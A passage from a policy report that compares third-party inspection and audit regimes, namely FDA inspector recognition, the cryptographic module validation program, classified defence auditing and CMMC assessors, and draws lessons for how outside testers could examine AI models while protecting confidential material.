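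The FDA used existing programmes for auditing regulators for much of the assessment. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) is an arrangement among more than 50 regulatory authorities, including the FDA. When an authority applies to join, inspectors from several member authorities read its laws and procedures, visit its offices, and accompany its staff on factory inspections. Similar joint teams later reassess members. The EU audits its national authorities against 78 indicators based on the PIC/S programme, with an addendum of its own, and in 2014 it invited the FDA to observe these audits.

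After observing an audit, the FDA did its own review of each country, examining conflict-of-interest policies, sample inspection reports, training records, the list of factories and the written procedures. It assessed countries separately because each has some freedom in how it applies EU law. The EU also assessed the FDA and finished in July 2017. The FDA finished assessing all the EU's authorities for human medicines in July 2019, nearly five years after the invitation. By July 2023, the FDA had certified every EU government's ability to protect trade secrets and obtained written agreements from all the authorities for human medicines.

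These assessments resemble the peer evaluation of accreditation bodies under the carbon rules. If a partner's inspections deteriorate, the FDA can suspend its recognition of that authority and send its own staff. The FDA would have to pay for those extra inspections, which gives it some reason to tolerate a mediocre partner. However, it keeps the right to inspect any factory at any time, and *Global Partnerships Yield Greater Efficiencies and Faster Access to Critical Medicines*, an article by the FDA official Miller, describes regular reassessments.

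Recognition is also limited in scope. According to Rieras and Noriega (2024), in *Introduction to FDA's Office of Trade and Global Partnerships*, the agreements exclude human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, and advanced treatments such as gene therapies. In 2023 the agreement with the EU covered routine inspections but not yet those the FDA makes before approving a particular drug. Either side may use the other's reports on factories in third countries such as India or China, but neither is obliged to.

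By mid-2023 the FDA had similar agreements with the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Extending the method to many more countries would be difficult, because both sides need a competent regulator. The National Academies cite an estimate by the World Health Organization that about 100 of its 194 member states lack a medicines regulator able to meet even basic requirements.

### The FDA's experiment with private inspectors

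For medical devices, the FDA tried a system closer to the accreditation of carbon verifiers. The law required it to inspect American factories making medium- and high-risk devices, such as syringes and pacemakers, every two years, but five or six years sometimes passed between visits. In 2002 Congress told the FDA to accredit private organisations whose inspections could replace its own. Many manufacturers already paid such organisations to inspect them for foreign regulators, so one visit could in principle satisfy several governments.

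Section 374 of the U.S. Code lets the manufacturer choose and pay the inspector, as in carbon verification, but has some stronger safeguards. An accredited organisation may have no financial or consulting tie to any manufacturer or supplier of products that the FDA regulates, even one it never inspects. It must keep what it learns confidential from everyone except the FDA. It must send its report to the FDA and the manufacturer at the same time, within three weeks, so the manufacturer cannot ask for changes before the regulator sees it. A carbon verifier, by contrast, gives its report to the client, which then submits it. The FDA makes the final decision on whether the factory complied.

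Under the FDA's *Inspection by Accredited Persons Under The Medical Device User Fee and Modernization* (2009), inspectors have a conflict of interest if their fee depends on the findings or if they inspect a company that employed them within the past 12 months. The FDA also treats a contract as a possible threat to independence if it provides a significant share of the inspecting organisation's income, which the EU's carbon rules don't address. If such relationships develop, the FDA may restrict a manufacturer's choice of inspector.

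GAO reviewed the programme's first years and found that the FDA had accredited 17 of the 23 organisations that applied, one of which later withdrew. Most of the organisations rejected in the first year were qualified. Congress had capped the number accredited that year at 15, so the FDA ranked the 19 qualified applicants by score and turned away the bottom four.

Before an accredited organisation could start work, each of its inspectors had to take classes and then complete three joint inspections with the FDA. On the first, the trainee mostly watched an FDA inspector. On the second, the trainee led while the FDA inspector observed and could help. On the third, the FDA inspector could only observe. This tests individual skill more directly than the EU's carbon rules do, under which the accreditation body watches only a sample of a verifier's staff.

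By the end of October 2006, only seven of the 16 remaining organisations had an inspector who had finished the training. They had taken part in 37 joint inspections. Since March 2004, when the FDA cleared the first organisation to work alone, they had carried out two independent inspections, one in the United States and one abroad. Over the same period, the FDA conducted up to 277 inspections that private inspectors might have been eligible to do.

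### Why manufacturers stayed away

GAO interviewed FDA officials and representatives of four accredited organisations, three industry associations and six manufacturers. The sample was too small to represent the industry, but the reasons they gave are easy to believe:

- An FDA inspection was free. The private organisations expected to charge $1,700 to $2,500 a day plus travel, and thought that covering the FDA's rules could add two days or more to an inspection for foreign regulators.
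- A manufacturer that asked for an inspection was volunteering for a risk it might otherwise not face for years. One industry representative asked why a company would pay for an inspection that could lead the FDA to close it down.
- The FDA might read the private report, find it unsatisfactory and send its own inspectors anyway.
- Some manufacturers doubted that one visit could really cover several countries' rules. Others were waiting for the FDA to clear the organisation they already used.

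The training also depended on factories volunteering to host it, and too few did. Some of the people GAO interviewed suspected that manufacturers feared an unusually strict visit, because the trainee and the FDA inspector might each try to show the other how thorough they were.

Private inspection did have one advantage for manufacturers. They could schedule it months ahead, whereas the FDA usually gave about a week's notice. Longer notice also gives a factory more time to hide problems, and researchers have studied whether unannounced inspections find more of them.

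Fear of leaks is not among the reasons GAO recorded. This is only weak evidence that manufacturers trusted the secrecy rules, because foreign governments had already authorised all the accredited organisations and some manufacturers were already letting them in. The case suggests that a regime can have careful rules on competence, independence and secrecy and still have almost no effect if firms are free not to take part.

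### From accredited inspectors to joint audits

Congress loosened the rules in 2007, letting a manufacturer use its chosen organisation without the FDA's prior approval if the FDA did not object or ask for more information within 30 days. By August 2009 the private inspectors had done more than 90 inspections in place of the FDA's own, up from two. The FDA had been making about 1,000 routine inspections a year of American factories in the same risk classes. The legal authority for the programme expires on 1 October 2027 unless Congress extends it again.

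Single visits on behalf of several governments did better in another form. When GAO reported, the FDA and Canada were setting up a pilot to test whether one inspection could meet both countries' requirements. A broader Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) followed, which now includes the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. They jointly assess private auditing organisations, partly by watching them at work. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the FDA can use the audit report in place of a routine inspection. In 2017 Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to recognise auditing organisations that such international bodies had recognised.

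MDSAP offered manufacturers a more certain saving than the earlier programme, and Canada made it hard to avoid. Since 2019 Canada has required an MDSAP certificate for all but the lowest-risk devices, so companies that want to sell them there have to admit an auditor. The EU has long required manufacturers of higher-risk devices to get a certificate from a private body, but this did not prevent the fraud by the French breast-implant maker PIP. Under MDSAP, regulators in several countries can read the same audit report, so a manufacturer receives fewer visits but has to trust more governments with what the auditor saw.

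## What the rules require of laboratories that test cryptographic modules

Device makers could wait for a free official inspection instead of using the FDA's private inspectors, but a company that wants to sell encryption to the US government must hire a private laboratory. It must show the laboratory the product's source code, then wait while officials from the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) review the laboratory's report. The United States and Canada announced the program in 1995, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, manages it jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

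### What a validation certificate attests

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, verifies digital signatures, or creates and stores keys. It can be a chip, a software library or a whole device. The modules awaiting validation in late November 2026 included Apple's encryption software, self-encrypting disk drives, internet routers and a device for postage meters. The vendor decides where the module's boundary lies, and the certificate covers only what is inside that boundary, so an application that uses a validated library may still handle keys insecurely.

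The current standard, FIPS 140-3, dates from March 2019. According to NIST, it takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and its tests from ISO/IEC 24759. The requirements fall into 11 areas, such as physical security, user authentication and the handling of keys, and get stricter over four levels. Hardware at Level 1 needs little physical protection, but at higher levels it must reveal tampering or react to it.

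According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), each requirement becomes a statement that must be true of the module, followed by the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must carry out. If the statement is that an operator can erase the secret keys, for example, the vendor would document where the module stores each key and how it erases that key, and the tester would trigger the erasure and check that nothing usable remained.

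A certificate means only that one version of a module passed these tests, so the module may still have flaws. Certificates are still valuable to vendors because US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need encryption. NIST tells agencies to regard data encrypted with anything else as "unprotected plaintext". Canada recommends validated modules to its departments but does not require them.

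If the vendor changes the module without a new validation or revalidation, the certificate no longer applies. A similar rule would be a heavy burden for AI developers, who often release new versions every few months.

### From vendor to certificate

The vendor picks an accredited laboratory and signs a contract with it. The vendor then hands over the documentation and either sends the module to the laboratory or prepares it for testing at the vendor's premises. The laboratory reads the design documents and source code and tests the module. It tests the encryption algorithms by comparing the module's outputs with known correct answers.

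Other tests need deeper access. In slides from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) told vendors to plan for access to the module's internals. He also mentioned non-disclosure agreements with partners whose technology is in the product. A vendor may therefore need another company's permission before showing the laboratory everything.

If the module fails a test, the laboratory tells the vendor, which fixes the problem and tries again. The laboratory submits a report only once it believes the module conforms. This lets the vendor fix flaws without embarrassment, but officials may never learn how many problems the laboratory found, which would have helped them judge how thoroughly the laboratory tested.

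Reviewers at NIST and the Canadian Centre read the report and send the laboratory their comments. The laboratory consults the vendor and replies, and the exchange continues until the reviewers are satisfied. If the laboratory takes more than 90 days to reply, NIST can put the review on hold. A module that has not been approved within 24 months of the start of its review may have to begin again. After approving a module, the reviewers issue a certificate and publish the module's security policy, a non-proprietary description that helps buyers decide whether the module suits them.

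| Material | Laboratory | US and Canadian authorities | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and design documents | Examines them | Rely mainly on the laboratory's report | Does not see them |
| Test report | Writes it | Review it | Does not see it |
| Security policy | Checks it, and sometimes drafts it | Review it | Can read it |
| The fact that testing has begun | Knows | Know if the laboratory tells them | Knows if the vendor agrees |

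The last row matters because news that a product is in testing can reveal a vendor's plans. Once the laboratory submits its report, the module enters a public queue, though NIST leaves a few modules there unnamed.

A leak of a cryptographic module's source code would usually do less damage than a leak of model weights, because the approved encryption algorithms are public and customers normally create their own keys after buying the product. A competitor with the code would gain the vendor's engineering work, and an attacker could look for flaws more easily, but neither would have the keys to customers' data.

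After a module is validated, anyone, including a competitor or an academic, can challenge its certificate in writing. The challenge must contain no proprietary information, because the CMVP forwards it unchanged to the laboratory that tested the module. The laboratory gives its opinion first, although it has a reason to defend its own work, and the CMVP then decides.

### How a laboratory becomes accredited

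The accreditation body is the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which is also part of NIST. A new laboratory must complete these steps, up to the accreditation decision, within a year of applying:

1. It applies, pays the fees and submits its quality system, the written procedures by which it works. NVLAP usually appoints a lead assessor of its own and one or more technical assessors from the CMVP, none of whom may have a conflict of interest with the laboratory.
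2. The assessors check the procedures against NIST's handbooks.
3. At least two testers pass an examination of about 100 questions on subjects such as physical security, algorithms and key management. They must normally retake it every four years.
4. The assessors visit the laboratory, typically for two or three days. The laboratory has 30 days to produce a satisfactory plan for correcting any deficiencies.
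5. The laboratory tests an artifact, a trial module that the assessors may supply, and writes a report on it as if for a real client. The CMVP judges the laboratory's competence from that report.
6. The CMVP makes a recommendation and NVLAP decides.
7. The accredited laboratory signs an agreement with NIST on fees and the protection of information. The version in the 2025 manual ran until 31 October 2026, and laboratories must sign again when an agreement expires.

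The trial module is a useful addition to the methods that carbon and drug regulators use. If NIST knows the module's flaws in advance, it can check whether the laboratory found them. Assessors who watch a carbon verifier at work may not know what errors the factory's data contain.

Accreditation lasts a year at a time. NVLAP visits the laboratory again after the first year and then every two years, and it can make unannounced visits in between. The laboratory must keep at least two certified testers and, after its first year, submit at least two test reports annually. This reporting requirement gives NIST regular evidence of the laboratory's skill, but it rules out a specialist that tests one unusual product every few years.

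### Independence from the vendor

A laboratory may not test a module if the laboratory designed or coded any part of it, wrote original documentation for it, such as design specifications, or has a financial interest in it. The laboratory may not own any part of the vendor, the two companies must have completely separate management, and they must do business under the same kind of contract the laboratory has with other clients.

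These rules cover much the same ties as the EU's carbon rules but are less strict about paperwork. A carbon verifier cannot draft the report it will check, but a cryptographic laboratory may write the module's security policy, user guidance and some technical descriptions, provided that the module is finished and the laboratory works only from the vendor's existing material. The laboratory must tell the CMVP which documents it wrote and keep a record linking them to the vendor's originals. Letting the laboratory write these documents probably saves time, because experienced testers know what the reviewers expect, but it also means that the laboratory is partly checking its own writing.

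The rules do not limit how many years a laboratory may test the same vendor's modules. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, and can take its next module elsewhere if it finds the laboratory too strict. The state guards against leniency mainly by keeping the final decision and reviewing the evidence for every new module itself, not just for a sample as in carbon verification. NIST's review should deter a laboratory from submitting weak evidence, though reviewers will struggle to notice a flaw in source code that the laboratory read carelessly or did not understand.

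A vendor can own the laboratory that runs its algorithm tests. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-162-2025* (2025) quotes a handbook that requires such a laboratory to be organisationally independent of the rest of the company. Self-testing is less risky here than elsewhere because each test has a known correct answer, but a dishonest company could still produce the right answers using software other than the product it sells.

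### Penalty points and leaks

NIST's reviewers give laboratories penalty points for poor submissions, often with an extra fee for the additional work:

- 1 point for basic errors in the process, such as a missing document
- 2 or 3 points for significant quality problems, such as technical claims that contradict one another
- 4 points for severe errors or misuse of the process, which include exposing or mishandling sensitive information and submitting an unfinished report to hold a place in the queue
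- 5 points for a security flaw in the module, or for deliberately misrepresenting it.

Repeated offences can carry more points, up to 5 for any one offence. If a laboratory collects 12 points in two years, which takes at least three offences, the CMVP recommends that NVLAP suspend its accreditation for this work. At 6 points, NIST advises the laboratory to recheck its reports in the queue, and it may pause them for up to 30 days. NIST can also impose points after validation if someone discovers a flaw that the laboratory missed, which gives laboratories some reason to look harder than the reviewers could.

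The rules explicitly require laboratories to protect confidential information. Laboratories must have procedures for protecting the data they store, process and transmit, and the staff who test modules must sign non-disclosure agreements. A laboratory that moves must explain a month in advance how it will transport sensitive information. A laboratory that changes owners must tell NVLAP and the CMVP within ten working days, which gives officials a chance to notice if a vendor's competitor has bought it, but only after the sale. NIST's reviewers are subject to the Trade Secrets Act because they are federal employees. The main restraints on laboratory staff are their non-disclosure agreements and ordinary trade secret law.

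The sanction for a serious leak has become less definite. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), the CMVP would respond to a breach of confidentiality by immediately recommending that the laboratory be suspended during an investigation. NIST revised the text on suspension in December 2024, and this rule is absent from the sections on points and suspension in the 2025 manual. Those sections list four failures that will lead to suspension: deficient reports, the loss of key staff, problems left uncorrected after a visit, and too few reports. NVLAP may still suspend a laboratory for violating the terms of its accreditation, and under the manual a breach of confidentiality could affect accreditation.

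### The queue

The CMVP ran short of officials to review every laboratory report. On 6 June 2024 it began to offer interim validations for modules submitted before 1 January of that year, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. An interim certificate lasts two years instead of the usual five, though the vendor could extend it to five by submitting an update. *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through validation, described the new approach to laboratories' work as "trust but verify". Corsec warned that government buyers might not accept interim certificates, but NIST says the certificates have greatly sped up the processing of submissions.

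The wait was still long for some modules in 2025. *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a page from sec-certs, a project that saves regular copies of the public queue, shows that an Intel network module joined on 7 June 2025, waited 250 days for its review to start, and then took 91 days to reach the final stage. According to sec-certs, an encryption library from TuxCare, a Linux support company, waited 212 days before its review began in April 2026. A BlackBerry module that sec-certs first recorded on 28 March 2026 appears to have reached the final stage on 23 November, about eight months later.

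Waiting continues after a review begins. *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (Geomys, 2026) reports that Geomys' module for the Go programming language had been under review since 4 December 2025 and that the laboratory had not yet received any comments.

On 30 November 2026, NIST had 181 modules in the queue and named 172 of them. Reviewers were working on 69 of these, and 52 were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments. Only 13 were waiting for a first review, nine of them for less than five weeks. The other four, all encrypted drives from SK hynix, had been waiting for more than 11 months. The reviewers may not be to blame for that delay, because a review cannot start until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee. Most modules now seem to reach a reviewer much sooner than in 2025, and laboratories and vendors seem to cause a good part of the remaining delay.

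NIST scheduled all remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026. Federal agencies can keep using modules on that list in existing systems but not in new ones, so a vendor whose replacement was still in the queue after that date could lose sales through no fault of its own.

NIST stopped accepting applications from new laboratories on 1 January 2025 because the CMVP did not have enough staff to assess them in time, and it set no date for resuming. CMVP specialists both review test reports and assess laboratories, so a backlog in one task can delay the other. While no new laboratories can apply, NIST may be more reluctant to suspend an existing one, because that laboratory's clients would have to find capacity at the others.

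### Automating the evidence

NIST hopes to reduce the work with software. In March, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), who include staff from NIST, a testing laboratory, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business, published a status report on the automation project. The project aims to build tools that would let organisations test their own products against FIPS 140-3 and send the results directly to NIST. A demonstration server was running by May 2025, according to *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* by atsec, the laboratory involved. In *New Publication*, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, invited comments until 1 June 2026 on a draft guide to submitting test evidence in a structured form.

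Structured evidence would let software catch missing or contradictory entries before an official reads the report. If vendors could also run more of the tests themselves, fewer outsiders would need to see their secrets. But NIST would then need another way to confirm that the vendor ran the right test on the right product, because it now relies largely on the laboratory for that. Some requirements are also easier to automate than others. Software can compare an algorithm's output with the correct answer, but a person still has to judge whether someone could open a device's casing without leaving a mark.

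### Common Criteria and the chip maker's secrets

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of technology, from operating systems to smart cards. It has a similar chain of responsibility. The vendor hires a laboratory that the national scheme has licensed or approved, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate.

The vendor can aim for one of seven assurance levels. At the lower levels, the laboratory works mostly from documentation and tests. From the fourth level up, the vendor must also make its source code or hardware design available, and the laboratory examines at least selected parts of it. The more confidence the buyer wants, the more the evaluation costs and the more secrets the vendor must expose. An evaluation is still a limited project on one product, unlike the continuing review of source code at Huawei's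 centre in Britain.

Smart cards raise a problem that the CMVP's three-way division between laboratory, authorities and public does not address. One company makes the chip and another adds software to turn it into a bank card or passport. The card's evaluators need to know how well the chip resists attack, but the chip maker does not want to share its design with the card company or a second laboratory.

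Common Criteria schemes solve this with composite evaluation. The chip's laboratory writes a full report for the chip maker and the certification body, then a shorter one for the laboratory that evaluates the finished card. The shorter report covers the attacks tried on the chip and the precautions that the card's software must take, but leaves out design details that the second laboratory does not need. The card company receives instructions for using the chip safely and can rely on the chip's certificate without learning how the chip works. In European practice, the shorter report generally goes out of date after 18 months because attackers' methods improve.

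The arrangement resembles the drug master file, except that the limited information goes to a second laboratory instead of a government reviewer. A chip maker has to reveal its design to only one laboratory, however many card companies buy the chip. But the second laboratory cannot easily repeat the first one's work, so an error in the chip's evaluation can pass into every product that uses the chip, as happened with the ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws.

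## What the rules require of auditors of classified defence work

A laboratory that tests cryptographic modules protects its clients' source code mainly through non-disclosure agreements. Before a private auditor can examine classified defence work, US officials also investigate the auditor and the auditor's firm. The government can require this because it controls classified information even when a contractor created it. The same files often contain the contractor's trade secrets, such as its labour rates and production methods.

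The United States classifies information at three levels, according to how much a leak could harm national security. A leak could cause damage at the Confidential level, serious damage at Secret, and exceptionally grave damage at Top Secret. Some especially sensitive work belongs to special access programmes, which are open only to people whom officials have approved by name.

### Three conditions for access

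The rules for private firms are in the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A private auditor must meet three conditions:

- The auditor's firm has a facility clearance, a government decision that the firm as a whole may have access to classified information.
- The auditor has a personal security clearance at the level of the material or higher.
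- The auditor has a need to know, meaning that whoever holds the information has decided that the auditor requires it for a particular official task.

The auditor must also sign an approved non-disclosure agreement, according to the definition of an authorised person in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Auditors who work for the government must have a personal clearance and a need to know too, but their agency does not require a facility clearance.

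To get a facility clearance, a firm must be organised under US law and need access for a legitimate government purpose, according to the eCFR. Its senior manager and security officer must hold personal clearances. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must also sponsor the firm. An accounting firm therefore can't get cleared first and look for classified work afterwards, whereas a carbon verifier or testing laboratory can seek accreditation before it has any clients.

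To get a personal clearance, an auditor fills in a long questionnaire on topics such as relatives abroad, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers, and an official decides whether anything in them suggests that the auditor might betray a secret or give in to pressure. Only US citizens qualify, though in rare cases non-citizens are granted limited access. The government then keeps checking criminal, financial and other records for new problems.

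An auditor must have both a clearance and a need to know to read a classified file, so two auditors with identical Top Secret clearances may be entitled to read quite different papers. An FDA inspector, by contrast, may read anything in a drug factory that bears on a possible violation. The need-to-know condition limits how much one disloyal auditor can take, but it also gives the people who run a secret programme some influence over who may audit it.

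### How officials examine foreign ownership

A firm whose staff are all trustworthy Americans might still have a foreign owner who could order it to hand over information. Part 117 therefore requires each firm to declare its foreign ties on a standard form. The form covers foreign shareholdings, directors, debts and contracts, as well as the share of income that comes from abroad. Officials then weigh how much influence those ties give foreigners, how sensitive the information is, and whether the owner's country has a record of spying on the United States.

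Foreign ownership does not automatically disqualify a firm. The government can accept an arrangement that keeps the owner away from the secrets, and the arrangement becomes stricter as the owner's power grows:

| Foreign owner's position | Usual arrangement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Holds shares but cannot appoint a director | Board resolution | The board formally undertakes to exclude the owner from classified information |
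| Can appoint a director but does not control the firm | Security control agreement | The owner keeps its seat, and cleared American outsiders join the board to oversee security |
| Controls the firm and wants a say in running it | Special security agreement | The outsiders outnumber the owner's directors, and the firm may need extra permission for the most sensitive material |
| Controls the firm but will give up running it | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared American citizens vote the owner's shares, and the owner keeps the profits and a veto over a few decisions, such as selling the firm |

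The government must approve the outsiders, and it checks each year whether the firm is keeping to the agreement. If the firm and the government can't agree on an arrangement, the firm doesn't get a clearance or loses the one it has.

The carbon and cryptographic rules screen for ties between the verifier and its client, because those ties could make the verifier lenient. The foreign-ownership rules screen for ties to someone who might want the secret. A verifier could pass either test and fail the other. An accounting firm with no link to any defence contractor might have a large foreign investor, while a wholly American-owned firm might depend on one contractor for most of its income.

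### One audit of a classified contract

Suppose a company is building a sensor for a secret satellite. The government has agreed to repay the company's costs plus a fee, and the company reports costs of $40 million for the year. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which the company neither chooses nor pays, checks whether the company spent the money and whether the contract allows the government to repay it.

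Until 2025, the auditor would have come from DCAA's Field Detachment, a separate unit for classified work. DCAA abolished it around 1 October 2025 and moved most of its work to three directorates that mainly handle unclassified audits, according to Fix (2025), in *DCAA Says Good-Bye to Its Field Detachment*. Fix, a consultant who spent more than 35 years at DCAA, wrote that headquarters would manage a few projects for the time being. *Reorganized and Refocused*, by the accounting firm GRF, explains that the new directorates correspond to branches of the armed forces. Former Field Detachment offices mostly kept the same contractors at first, so the company would probably have met familiar auditors. Over time, more of DCAA's managers will have to learn to manage classified work.

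DCAA assigns an auditor with the right clearance. If the satellite belongs to a special access programme, the programme's officials must also approve the auditor by name and explain the programme's security rules to them. *CAM Chapter 15* (2024), part of DCAA's audit manual, lists a liaison service for such programmes separate from the agency's ordinary liaison work.

As in other audits, DCAA's *CAM Chapter 04* (2025) provides for a notification letter, an opening meeting with the contractor, discussions during the work and a closing meeting. For classified work, the company's security officer must also confirm the auditor's clearance before the visit. The auditor leaves any phone outside and reads the classified papers in a secure room, usually at the company's site.

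Much of the audit requires little knowledge of the sensor. The auditor compares the company's claim with its ledgers, timesheets and invoices, and may need to see a classified work order to confirm that a part went into this satellite rather than a commercial one. An auditor can usually establish that engineers worked 900 hours on a component without learning how the component works. The need-to-know rule is therefore easier to apply to an auditor than to a tester who has to find flaws in the design.

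Federal rules treat a paraphrase of classified information as classified, so an auditor's notes are subject to the same rules as the classified papers they summarize. The auditor has to keep classified notes in an approved safe or on a computer system approved for that level of classification, and leave them out of the ordinary audit file. A supervisor who checks the work needs the same access as the auditor.

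DCAA's report goes to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. Government readers without a clearance can receive an unclassified version. In it, the auditor might question $1.2 million of subcontract costs because the company had no invoices for them, without identifying the subcontractor or what it supplied. Any classified detail goes into a separate document for cleared readers. The public normally sees neither, because even the unclassified report contains the company's confidential costs, which the Trade Secrets Act protects.

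A specialised unit does not guarantee good security. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2017), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, found that the Field Detachment, the one part of DCAA that existed to handle secrets, had not followed the department's rules for safeguarding classified information. For example, it lacked agreements on sharing secure premises for some of its locations and had not carried out classification reviews. These were failures of procedure, not leaks. The officials who oversee special access programmes had asked for the investigation.

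DCAA also hires private accountants to check some contractors' costs. Inside Government Contracts' *DCAA Built a Valuable Bench of Independent Public Accountants* (2025) reports that DCAA planned 100 such audits a year in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and 200 a year from 2021 to 2025, but did fewer. Changes to its sampling and its criteria for assigning audits left fewer for the firms. DCAA considered using the firms more but decided against it, partly to preserve its own staff's expertise, although its workforce was shrinking. GAO recommended that DCAA formally assess the firms' future role, and the department promised Congress a plan by April 2026.

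### Private accountants and the department's own accounts

The Defense Department also publishes its own accounts, which must be audited. Federal law has the department's inspector general choose the auditor. In practice, the inspector general hires private accounting firms to audit the army, the navy and other parts of the department, supervises their work, and gives the opinion on the department as a whole. The firms' staff need clearances to examine classified records.

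The people who prepare the accounts therefore don't choose their auditors, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of carbon verification. But the inspector general is not fully independent, because the Secretary of Defense may stop an audit that needs access to certain intelligence or operational plans if stopping it is necessary for national security. The Secretary must then explain the decision to Congress.

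Clearances let auditors see classified records, but the audited accounts are meant for the public. In 2016, as it prepared for its first full audit, the department warned that ordinary accounting rules would force it to reveal classified facts. The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which sets accounting rules for the US government, responded with *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (SFFAS 56) in 2018. It lets agencies alter their published accounts in three ways.

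An agency may move an amount from one line to another, or leave out a required disclosure, if its net cost and net position stay the same. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it spends $6 billion on satellites, $3 billion on aircraft and $1 billion on a secret programme that should have its own line. It may publish $7 billion for satellites and $3 billion for aircraft. The total of $10 billion is correct, but a reader will think the satellites cost $1 billion more than they did.

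An agency may also leave a whole organisation out of its accounts and let another agency include it, which can change the totals of both. Finally, the board can issue interpretations that allow other changes, including changes to the totals. These interpretations may be classified. If so, the board announces the unclassified title, but only people who have clearance and need the text can read it.

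Every agency must print the same sentence explaining that the standards allow such changes to accounts, and no agency may reveal whether it made any. The agency does tell its cleared auditor what it changed. Under the standard, the altered accounts still count as following accepted accounting principles, so the auditor can approve them. An auditor's approval normally assures readers that the figures are right in all important respects, but here it assures them only that the figures are either right or altered by the agency in a permitted way.

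The department's inspector general opposed the change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Financial Accounts May Be “Modified” to Shield Classified Programs* quotes the inspector general's office asking whether the standard would permit false amounts meant to mislead readers, and arguing that "no accounting guidance should allow this type of accounting entry". The office also doubted that summary figures would reveal secrets. Kearney & Company, an accounting firm, proposed that agencies keep the ordinary rules and then classify the accounts or black out the secret parts. The CIA supported the change, arguing that protecting classified information takes precedence over financial statements.

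The board replied that without the standard, agencies might have to classify their entire accounts, which could also force much of the government-wide report to be classified. It also rejected a compromise under which only the agencies that had made changes would disclose that they had, because readers could then have identified the agencies with information to hide and noticed the year a new one joined them.

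That reasoning is sound but incomplete. If only some agencies published a warning, readers could infer something from which ones did. But the board did not show that blacking out a few lines would always reveal too much, and a reader of a redacted report at least knows that something is missing. The board also dropped a proposal to require records reconciling the altered figures with the true ones, because it expected agencies to keep such records anyway. The public must therefore rely on cleared auditors and on members of Congress who can read the classified accounts.

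### Private assessors for sensitive but unclassified information

Most military suppliers never see a classified document, but many hold drawings or specifications that could help an enemy. The government calls such material controlled unclassified information. Contractors have to protect it by meeting 110 security requirements published by NIST, and for years the Defense Department largely relied on their own assurances that they did.

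The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to check whether defence contractors protect controlled unclassified information. The US Department of Defense completed the programme's rules, part 170 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in October 2024, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. At Level 2, the main level for this information, some contractors assess themselves, while others must hire an accredited private assessor every three years. Government staff assess the few companies that need Level 3.

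The contractor chooses and pays its assessor, as in carbon verification. A nonprofit organisation called the Cyber AB is the only accreditation body. Part 170 borrows several safeguards from the world of classified work and adds others:

- **Ownership.** An assessor firm must declare its foreign ties on the same form that firms use for a facility clearance, and officials can reject it.
- **Background checks.** Assessment staff undergo the investigation normally used for a Secret clearance, but they do not receive a clearance at the end of it.
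- **The assessor's own network.** Before a firm can assess anyone, a government team tests its computer systems against the same 110 requirements.
- **Competence.** Individual assessors must pass examinations. The firm must meet the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, within 27 months of its authorisation. Part 170 still names the 2012 edition.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Nobody may assess a company that they helped to prepare for certification in the previous three years.
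- **Appeals.** A contractor that disputes a result complains first to the assessor firm and then to the Cyber AB, whose decision is final.

The government's test of the assessor's network is demanding and has no real equivalent in the carbon rules. The Cyber AB (2026), the accreditation body's response to a government consultation, notes that some firms have failed the test. The accreditation body also had to pass it.

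Part 170 also limits what the assessor takes away. The contractor keeps the evidence for six years and computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The assessor uploads the list of hashes to a government system along with the results. In a later dispute, officials can confirm that the contractor is showing them the original files, even though the assessor, unlike a carbon verifier, never kept a copy. Hashes would suit tests of AI models because a developer could later prove which version a tester had examined without letting the weights leave its premises.

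### The suspended phase

According to the Cyber AB, by August 2026 the programme had more than 110 assessor firms and more than 1,100 certified assessors, who had issued about 2,000 Level 2 certificates since early 2025. About 80% of the firms were small businesses. The department had estimated in its rule that about 76,600 companies would eventually need a certificate from a private assessor. At the average pace so far, certifying them all would take about 60 years, and each certificate lasts only three years. The Cyber AB expected capacity to grow enough by the end of 2028, but experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the programme needed thousands of assessors and had only around 100.

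GAO found that the department relied on private assessors without documenting what it would do if there were too few of them. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO pointed out that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the programme.

Many new contracts were due to require private assessments from 10 November 2026. On 13 July the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended that phase. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed costs that were driving innovative companies out of defence work, and ordered a 60-day review. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported a US Small Business Administration estimate that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800. Contractors must still protect the information. According to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*, contracting officials may require only self-assessments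 during the pause, and the government will carry out some assessments itself.

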